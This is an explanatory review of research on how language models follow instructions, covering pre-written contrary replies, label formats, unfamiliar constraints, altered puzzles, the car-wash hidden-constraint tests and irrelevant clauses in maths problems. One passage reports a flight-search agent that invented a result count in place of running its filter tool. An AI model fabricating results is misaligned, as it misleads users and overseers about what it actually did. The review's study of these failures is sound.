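In the simplest version, the user tells the model to answer "USA" to every question, then asks who wrote *Anna Karenina*, the chemical symbol for oxygen, and the capital of Ireland. After each question comes the reply "EU", which the researchers wrote in advance. After a set number of these exchanges, the user asks for the atomic number of carbon, and the model writes its own reply for the first time. "USA" scores 1 and "EU" scores 0.

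Five conditions used fixed outputs like these. In eight others, the model had to carry out a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were French translations. For each model and condition, Camassa and Shiller ran 35 trials at each of 12 conversation lengths, from 1 to 50 pre-written replies. The table shows how often each model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and the number of contrary replies at which this rate first fell to 50% or below.

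| Model | Fixed output | Falls to half at | Task | Falls to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
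| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Mean | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

These figures come from the main results in the paper's 19 May 2026 version. In a separate comparison of models with and without reasoning, the paper gives a fixed-output figure of 17% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, instead of the 10% in the main results. It doesn't explain the difference.

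The averages depend on which lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths have eight or fewer contrary replies, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly through four replies and never afterwards would average 33%. The mean of 7 in the table is also misleading, because it excludes Llama 3.3, which never fell to half, and because one model that didn't fall to half until 50 contrary replies raises it. The median model fell to half after two contrary replies.

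Models can follow an instruction less reliably in longer conversations, even without contrary replies, because the instruction is further back. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended conversations, reports that instruction following drops by more than 11% between the first and last of 50 turns when a model has a single instruction to follow. This might explain some of the decline at 50 replies, but not why some models stop obeying after one or two.

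General ability doesn't explain the ranking for fixed outputs. Camassa and Shiller found no significant correlation with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or with IFBench, a test of instruction following. They also found that OLMo 3.1 followed fixed-output instructions 4% of the time after instruction tuning alone. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to 11%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning added nothing. Camassa and Shiller have no explanation for why the two Llama models did so much better than the rest.

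### Instructions that go against a model's habits

The content of an instruction affects how often a model follows it. When researchers told the models to answer "I love being helpful" after earlier replies of "I hate being helpful", the models obeyed 32% of the time on average. Swapping the two sentences lowered this to 18%. With "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the models obeyed 33% of the time when told to give the true statement and 23% when told to give the false one.

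The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which obeyed 87% of the time when the requested sentence was positive or true and 6% when it was negative or false. Its average of 49% is far from both rates. When the requested sentence was negative or false, the pattern was also the sentence that training favours, so the 6% can't be attributed to pattern following alone. The neutral condition with "USA" and "EU" avoids this problem, and the other figures imply that Opus obeyed about 60% of the time there.

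Models also have trouble with such instructions when no earlier replies contradict them. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that models struggle with instructions that go against conventions they learned in training. For coding agents, *Harness-IF* (2026) measured a smaller effect. Across 12 models, accuracy on rules that opposed a model's usual behaviour averaged 5.8 points below its overall accuracy, and every model did worse on these rules. Earlier replies that contradict an instruction seem to make it much harder to follow than a conflict with the model's usual behaviour does.

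### Why tasks resist the pattern better

Most models obeyed more often when they had a task to carry out than when they had to repeat a fixed phrase. The tasks differed from the fixed outputs in two ways that could explain this. The model usually had to engage with the question, and the earlier replies varied from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these with two further kinds of instruction:

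- **Classification:** the model labels each question "science" or "humanities", after replies that all read "economics". It has to engage with the question, but the earlier replies are identical.
- **Random facts:** the model ignores the question and writes one to three sentences about an animal, after replies about geography, or the reverse. It doesn't have to engage with the question, but the earlier replies vary.

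They tested three models:

| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Random facts, animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the eight tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, engaging with the question helped only a little, while writing varied text alone matched or exceeded the results for the tasks. Camassa and Shiller therefore attribute the improvement to the variety of the output. They suggest that this is because of attention heads that copy repeated text. If every earlier reply is "EU", such a head has one obvious word to copy, while 50 different passages about rivers and mountains don't favor any particular next word. Camassa and Shiller didn't examine the models' internals to test this.

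The experiment makes engagement an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't isolate variety, because the varied replies were also longer. Separating the two effects would require testing long identical replies or short varied ones. Llama 3.3 shows the opposite pattern, doing worst on random facts, so something other than length or variety must help it in the fixed-output conditions.

### Correct reasoning and a wrong answer

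Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and both did better with it. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% for fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% for tasks. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% for fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% for tasks.

The remaining failures are of different kinds. In one trial, Hermes-4 had to answer "USA" after eight replies of "EU". Its reasoning identified the earlier replies as mistakes to correct and reached the right answer, "USA", but this had no effect on the output, which was "EU".

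In another trial, the reasoning itself went wrong. Hermes-4 had to translate into Russian after 43 translations into French, and decided that the user had probably meant French. In a third, it concluded that its programming prevented it from saying "I hate being helpful". A reader who saw only the final answers couldn't tell these cases apart. Camassa and Shiller chose the three traces as illustrations and don't report how common each kind is.

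They also asked models to predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials, so always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3's predictions were far less accurate. It predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%. Making a prediction also changed how often some models followed the instruction. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 41% to 14%.

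### Whether continuing the pattern is a mistake

A user who has received 43 French translations and keeps asking questions may well be happy with French. On this view, Hermes-4 made a reasonable inference about what the user wanted, and the experiment penalises models for using the context. In-context learning depends on such inferences, because examples often convey a task better than a description does.

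To test this, Camassa and Shiller told some models in the first message that the earlier replies would be pre-written, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the requested answer. They ran the "USA" condition this way on six models, with 15 trials at each length.

| Model | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
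| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The two Gemma models gained a lot, which gives the objection some support, but part of the gain may come from the longer message repeating the instruction. Gemini still failed 89% of the time, even though it no longer had a reason to treat the earlier replies as accepted by the user. GPT-5.2 starts so much higher here than in the main results that these runs probably used reasoning.

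Chance can't plausibly explain Llama's fall from 100% to 52% with 15 trials at each of several lengths, though Camassa and Shiller attribute it to the small sample. The message may have confused the model by naming the unwanted answer as well as the wanted one. Across all six models, the average gain was 8 points, with a 95% interval from −25 to +41, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the information helps in general.

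The short conversations are better evidence against the objection. With a fixed output, four of the 13 models obeyed the instruction half the time or less after a single contrary reply. A user who gets one wrong answer and moves on to the next question has hardly accepted a new rule, and the instruction covered every question in the conversation. The objection is more persuasive for long conversations. It is also more persuasive for tasks, where only Hermes-4's obedience fell to half after one reply.

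A model can follow the pattern of an earlier reply even when doing so means making up information. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes this in a working flight-search agent. The developers started a session with a reply that announced 40 results and displayed them in a table. When asked to filter the results, the agent imitated the format and invented a new count instead of running its filter tool. It did this in all five runs, even with a more strongly worded prohibition in its instructions. When the earlier turn showed the tool in use, the agent ran the tool in all five runs, with or without the stronger wording. The paper stresses that this was not a controlled experiment, since it covered one route and one model.

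### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

An instruction can also fail because of its format, even without contrary replies. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2026) gave 20 instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and varied only the labels of the four options. They instructed the models to respond with only the letter, number or Roman numeral, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right label exactly.

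| Labels | Average of 20 models | Llama 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Phi-3 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1% | 80.6% | 79.6% | 64.4% |
| A, B, C, D | 42.2% | 47.5% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6% | 8.4% | 78.7% | 0.0% |

Random choices among the four labels would score 25%, so Phi-3's near-zero scores can't come from ignorance. It must have written something other than the bare label. Exact matching counts "B. Paris" as wrong even if B is the right option, so much of the difference probably reflects how models format their answers. Such answers still fail to follow the instruction and would break a program that expects a bare label, but they don't mean that Roman numerals make a model less knowledgeable.

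Familiarity also doesn't fully explain the results. The models did better when multiple-choice options were labeled with numbers, even though letters are the usual labels. Lim and Lim attribute the gap partly to how models split text into tokens and to patterns learned in training.

When they removed the text of the options and left only the labels, accuracy with letters was 13.9%. If a valid label is right a quarter of the time, the models gave one in only about 56% of cases. This is weaker evidence against the models, because it would be sensible to reply that the options are missing.

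Adding three solved examples in the right format gave no significant improvement. So examples can override an instruction they contradict, but may not be enough to make a model follow one they agree with. However, these two findings come from different models and tasks, and some models hardly needed help. For example, the three scores for Qwen 2.5 32B differ by little more than a point. The tests also used compressed versions of the models, and only about 700 questions for the largest ones.

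### Constraints that models have not practised

Models do well on IFEval, the most widely used test of precise instruction following. It uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether this skill extends to other constraints. Their test, IFBench, adds constraints of 58 new types to 300 requests. One new type requires the reply to contain two statements for every question.

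Leading models of the time scored below 50% on IFBench. In *STAIF* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval and 38.7% on IFBench, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4% and 39.7%. Pyatkin and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models overfit to the familiar constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole gap.

The researchers got cleaner evidence by changing only the number in a constraint. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. Across constraints of this kind, the model consistently scored lower than one trained on the tested range, so its skill depended partly on the values it was trained on.

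Training on more types of constraint helps models follow types they haven't seen. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Tülu model on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, which rates replies to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The training rewarded only meeting the constraint, so a model could neglect the request itself. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, models trained this way tended to satisfy the restriction at the expense of the recipe.

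The best scores are now much higher because of newer models. Price Per Token (2026), a site that republishes results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, listed MiniMax M3 first on 2 December 2026 with 82.9%, against an average of 50.0% across 242 models. These scores measure performance on unseen constraints less clearly than the first ones did, because the 58 constraint types are public. Developers also have a reason to train models on them, because Artificial Analysis counts IFBench towards its overall ranking of models, according to Ai2, the institute behind the test. It is therefore unclear whether unfamiliar constraints still lower the best models' scores as much as they did in 2025.

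Recent models still have trouble with constraints that apply to a whole reply. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIFT* by asking models for documents on a given topic. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section of an outline, but 0.71 when there was no outline and every constraint applied to the whole document, even though it then had far fewer constraints to meet. Kimi K3 fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Another language model graded many of the constraints and agreed only moderately well with human graders, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-5.5's drop of 0.25 is probably real.

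## When one changed fact should change the answer

A request can resemble one that appeared many times in a model's training data but differ in a detail that changes the right answer. If the model follows the overall resemblance, it gives the usual answer anyway. Researchers test for this by changing one fact in a request and checking whether the answer changes too, much as they changed the endings of famous quotations to study how much models rely on context.

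### Familiar puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and edited each one to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour.

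They can't. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between the numbers of any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons are maroon, there are no purple or yellow ones, and the difference between those two colours is zero. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of three can't turn any of these into zero.

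The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 are maroon. The table shows how often models correctly answered each version of the 97 puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
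| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% |

Every model did worse on the easy versions, by 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). To find out why, four annotators read the solutions and marked any that contained assumptions or steps from the original puzzle. o1 got 39 easy versions wrong, and 32 of those solutions contained remnants of the original. In 22 of them, o1 had reproduced the original solution almost exactly. For GPT-4o, 63 of 78 wrong solutions contained remnants.

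Correct answers could contain them too. o1 rightly answered that the chameleons in the easy version could all become the same colour, but it got there by adapting the proof for the original puzzle. It showed that the argument about threes no longer rules out an all-maroon island, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach that state. Its answer never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones can pair off.

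Malek and colleagues also reworded 64 of the easy versions, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became football fans: 31 support Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. All nine models tested did better on the reworded versions, by between 5 points and 19 points, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%. Since the reasoning required was the same, this is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors.

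It doesn't account for all of them. o1's score rose from 50% to 59%, still below the 77% it had scored on the hard originals. Perhaps it still recognised the old puzzle despite the football fans, or perhaps it makes ordinary mistakes on easy questions and its score on the originals came largely from memory.

The strongest model, o3, showed no drop on these 64 puzzles, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions. These scores must come from different runs or different grading from those in the table, since o3 made only 12 errors on all 97 originals there, and a score of 73% on 64 puzzles implies about 17 errors.

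*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The paper describes the models' accuracy on the unchanged puzzles as near-perfect. But on the variants, human evaluators marked o3 correct 59.7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

Some of the variants are odd enough that a model could get them wrong without reciting an old solution. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog arrives without wet fur and without using the bridge. The heat rules out a frozen river, but a model might not think of a bald dog unprompted. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. The narrower version of this one asks whether it's more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

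They sorted the steps in the models' reasoning into categories such as unsupported assumptions and invalid deductions, but had no category for steps that came from the original puzzle, so their evidence about the cause is weaker than that of Malek and colleagues.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried prompts that forbid outside knowledge and assumptions about missing information. These raised the accuracy of five smaller open models on the altered puzzles by 4.7 to 10.1 points. That gain alone doesn't show that the models read the puzzles more carefully, because a prompt that only makes a model less likely to give the well-known answer to a familiar puzzle could also raise accuracy on the altered puzzles, while lowering it on the originals.

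### Walking to the car wash

These puzzles include the decisive fact, but people asking for everyday advice often leave it out because it seems too obvious to mention. In a question that spread on social media in February 2026, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. It also cites a follow-up by the company Opper AI, in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, so the short distance works as a shortcut to that answer.

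A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question is right, but it might have taken a different shortcut. It may have worked out that the car has to come along, or it may simply favour driving whenever someone asks this kind of question. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish these two cases. The car can now stay at home, so the sensible answer is to walk, but a model that favours driving will still say "drive".

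Li and colleagues therefore ask every question in two versions. In the active version, a hidden constraint requires a particular action, such as driving. In the removed version, a small edit takes the constraint away. Selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often the model chooses the required action in the active version, and p_R is how often it still chooses that action in the removed version.

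| Behaviour | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always walks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Drives only when the car is needed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on 100 pairs | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

An ordinary test contains only active versions and measures p_A, so the model that always drives gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 also has a perfect p_A, but it chose the more cautious action in 18% of the cases that didn't call for it, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82.

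A coin toss scores 0 on selectivity (S), so selectivity shouldn't be read as an accuracy. The average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + S)/2, or 0.91 for Opus, so the ordinary test overstates Opus's accuracy by 0.09. In general, the overstatement is half the difference between how often a model applies a constraint that isn't there and how often it misses one that is.

### What happens as the distance changes

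If a model understands that the car must be at the car wash, the distance shouldn't affect whether it chooses walking or driving. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop.

They compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "walk" and "drive" as its answer:

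s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "walk" than to "drive". At a score of 2.2, "walk" is nine times as likely. If the hidden constraint determined the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance and roughly constant.

| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
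|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

The need to bring the car lowered the score in every model, so the models respond to it. But the car-wash curve kept a similar shape to the coffee curve, with a correlation of at least 0.80, and moved down by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. For six of the models, this drop was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances. Qwen3-32B preferred driving to the car wash only at distances of 2 kilometres or more, probably because of the distance.

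GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking, which a small shift reversed. The similar shape of the curves is not strong evidence for this by itself, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate, and a long distance is an additional reason to drive. But the model's answers about a flat tyre support their explanation. When the trip was to a tyre shop that would replace the tyre, GPT-OSS-120B slightly preferred walking at 10 metres and preferred driving only at 100 metres or more.

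The curve can also shift enough that a model always answers correctly. In another experiment, the researchers varied the price of a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the user needed. The price affected all six models' scores, but five preferred the suitable business at every price.

These experiments measure the probability of each answer before the model has written any reasoning, which may be why GPT-OSS-20B appears to favour walking 100 kilometres for coffee. The scores are useful for showing how two influences combine, but they're a poor guide to what a model would tell a user after thinking.

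### Which constraints models miss

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 test prompts and had 14 models answer them in their own words. In 142 of the prompts, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with a hidden constraint. The models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the kind of constraint.

| Hidden constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
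|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window | The shop has closed | 81.7% |
| What a business offers | Tyre repair at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| What a method can do | Moving a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A broken precondition | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worst on questions where an object had to be present. Even GPT-5.4, which scored 84.0% overall, got only 60.6% of these right. GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that consistently preferred driving in the distance experiment, scored 31.7% on them and had the lowest overall accuracy of all 14. So its success on the car-wash question didn't extend to similar ones.

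Nineteen of the scenarios had three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium cue and 84.3% with a weak one, which fits the finding that the cue and the constraint have opposing effects on the answer.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) also found that models struggle with this kind of constraint. The test has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, one of which includes questions such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car across the street. Eight models averaged 40% on that category, although it contains only five questions. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its overall score by about three points but lowered accuracy in some categories. Tang poses each question on its own, so the test can't show whether a model always picks the cautious option.

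Li and colleagues' 500 prompts include versions with the constraint removed, and 11 of the 14 models were less accurate on those than on the active versions. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint, so a model could respond to any of the differences. For example, the user in one active prompt needs a clean car for a road trip tomorrow, while in the rewrite the user is collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday.

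### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs in which the two versions differ by one small edit and by at most two words in length. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which is light enough for most people to carry, unlike a couch. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the preferred action for each version and that action changed with the edit.

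Ten models chose between two labelled options, seven times for each version. The researchers varied the order of the options across scenarios so that a habit of choosing the first or last one wouldn't decide the scores.

| Model | Chose the action when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
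| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that had been removed more often than they overlooked constraints that were present. GPT-5.4, for instance, overlooked the constraint in 8% of its answers to active versions but still applied it in 31% of its answers to removed versions. An ordinary test with only active versions would have overstated every model's accuracy and ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth.

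The models answered too consistently for random guessing to explain this. Opus changed its usual answer correctly in 81 pairs and usually chose the cautious action for both versions in the other 19. Llama 4 Scout changed its usual answer correctly in only 41 pairs. It usually chose the cautious action for both versions in 39 pairs and the tempting action for both in 19.

Objects that must be present are an exception to the overall pattern. On the 16 pairs of this kind, the models missed the constraint 27% of the time and applied it unnecessarily 19% of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, their answer was "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Across the active versions of these pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the required action in 47% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it every time.

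Stating the constraint outright helped most with the models that had missed it more often. Llama 4 Scout chose the required action 16 points more often when the researchers added that the couch was far too heavy to carry, or a similar clause for the other scenarios, than when they added an irrelevant clause of similar length. The seven models that had missed the fewest constraints gained at most seven points. This suggests that the weaker models could often use the fact when it was stated, but didn't supply it themselves.

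Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, though their consequences can differ. Driving to the car wash for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking there to have the car washed means going home again to get the car. A model might therefore reasonably favour driving when the purpose of the trip is unclear. That would justify some of the excess caution, but not much here, because the question includes the purpose and human raters took the cautious action only 10% of the time.

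However, the human score of 0.87 is probably too high a standard. The researchers used the same ratings to calculate it and to choose which pairs to keep, so they had already removed pairs that people disagreed about. New raters would probably be less consistent. Li and colleagues say that nine of the ten models were less selective than people, but the 95% intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all include the human score. The evidence is much stronger for the six lowest-scoring models.

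Making models choose between two options also rules out answers that a user might find helpful, such as "walk, unless you want the car washed". The models are versions available in July 2026, and newer ones may do better. Some may also have been trained on discussions of the car-wash question, which could raise p_A without raising selectivity if they only learned to say "drive".

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

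Early studies reported that better prompts greatly reduced the car-wash error. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. Without special instructions, the model never recommended driving. When told to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order, it recommended driving 85% of the time. When instead given details about the user's car, including that it was parked in the driveway, it did so only 30% of the time. With the instruction, the car details and some further background, it recommended driving every time.

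Jo argues that the step for describing the task made the difference. In all 17 successful answers to the four-step prompt, the model had written that the car needed to get to the car wash, while in the three failures it had written about getting the person there. But all these answers are to one question, and Jo didn't test a version in which walking was right, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well.

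The gain also depended on the rest of the prompt. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), put the four steps into the much longer prompt of a working interview-coaching product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in 100% of trials with only the short prompt, but with the longer one it did so in 0% of trials with one user profile and 30% with another. The product's prompt also asked for specifics first, and Jo suggests that this made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. One reply recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be there. The follow-up had no trials without the four steps, so it doesn't show how much they helped the newer model.

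In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on a larger scale, using 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request includes costs, times or other figures that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases. Prompts with an instruction to check feasibility or a warning that something might be wrong raised this rate substantially on the two models tested with them.

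They also found that four models sometimes noticed the problem in a question but helped with the impossible plan anyway. When asked about the underlying fact by itself, each model gave a sound answer in more than 90% of those cases, which is good evidence that ignorance wasn't the main problem there. The evidence for the prompts is weaker, because every question in the test contains a trap. A more suspicious model will find more traps, but it may also object to plans that would work. The researchers also used four of the 12 tested models to select questions that models had failed, so the scores don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

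Li and colleagues tried four prompts on their matched pairs, where too much suspicion would count against a model. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, to break the goal into steps or resources, or to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The table shows how each prompt changed selectivity.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine it unavailable |
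|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

Of the 12 results for the first three prompts, only the gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking R1 to imagine the resource unavailable caused the largest change, which was a loss. It hardly affected R1's answers when a constraint applied, but made R1 act as if a constraint applied when none did 31 points more often, which an ordinary test would have missed.

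A total score can hide the same problem even when a test includes both kinds of question. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts it answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on prompts with a hidden constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The improvement came from prompts without a hidden constraint, where the share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

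GPT-5.4's results are harder to explain. The same instruction improved its results on the 500 prompts both with and without a constraint, but lowered its selectivity on the matched pairs. Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the tests caused this, because the questions, the answer format and the grading all changed. They didn't test Jo's four steps, and they tried only one wording of each prompt. Their results show that large gains on questions with an active constraint need to be checked against questions with the constraint removed, but don't rule out a prompt that would improve both.

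Using a language model to grade the answers can introduce errors. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions mentioned the constraint from the active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it graded all 480 correctly. The first set of instructions would have made the tested models seem to apply absent constraints far more often than they did.

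## When irrelevant text changes the answer

Besides responding to relevant facts, a model should keep its answer when someone adds irrelevant text. Researchers have tested this by adding a pointless clause to a maths problem or pages of nonsense before an exam question.

### Five small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

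The researchers also tested problems with an extra clause that mattered to the solution.

| Model | Original problem | Extra useful clause | Extra irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 68.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 53.8% | 18.6% |

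The useful clause hardly affected the three strongest models, so the extra length can't explain why they did so much worse with the irrelevant one. A more likely explanation is that school problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need. A model that uses every number in its calculations will do well on such problems, which fits the definition of a shortcut.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also hypothesise that current language models can't reason logically. Their test doesn't establish that, because a model that misinterprets a question can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer. Some of the added clauses are easy to misinterpret, though the one in the kiwi problem is less so. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a person might assume that it was mentioned for a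 reason.

Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

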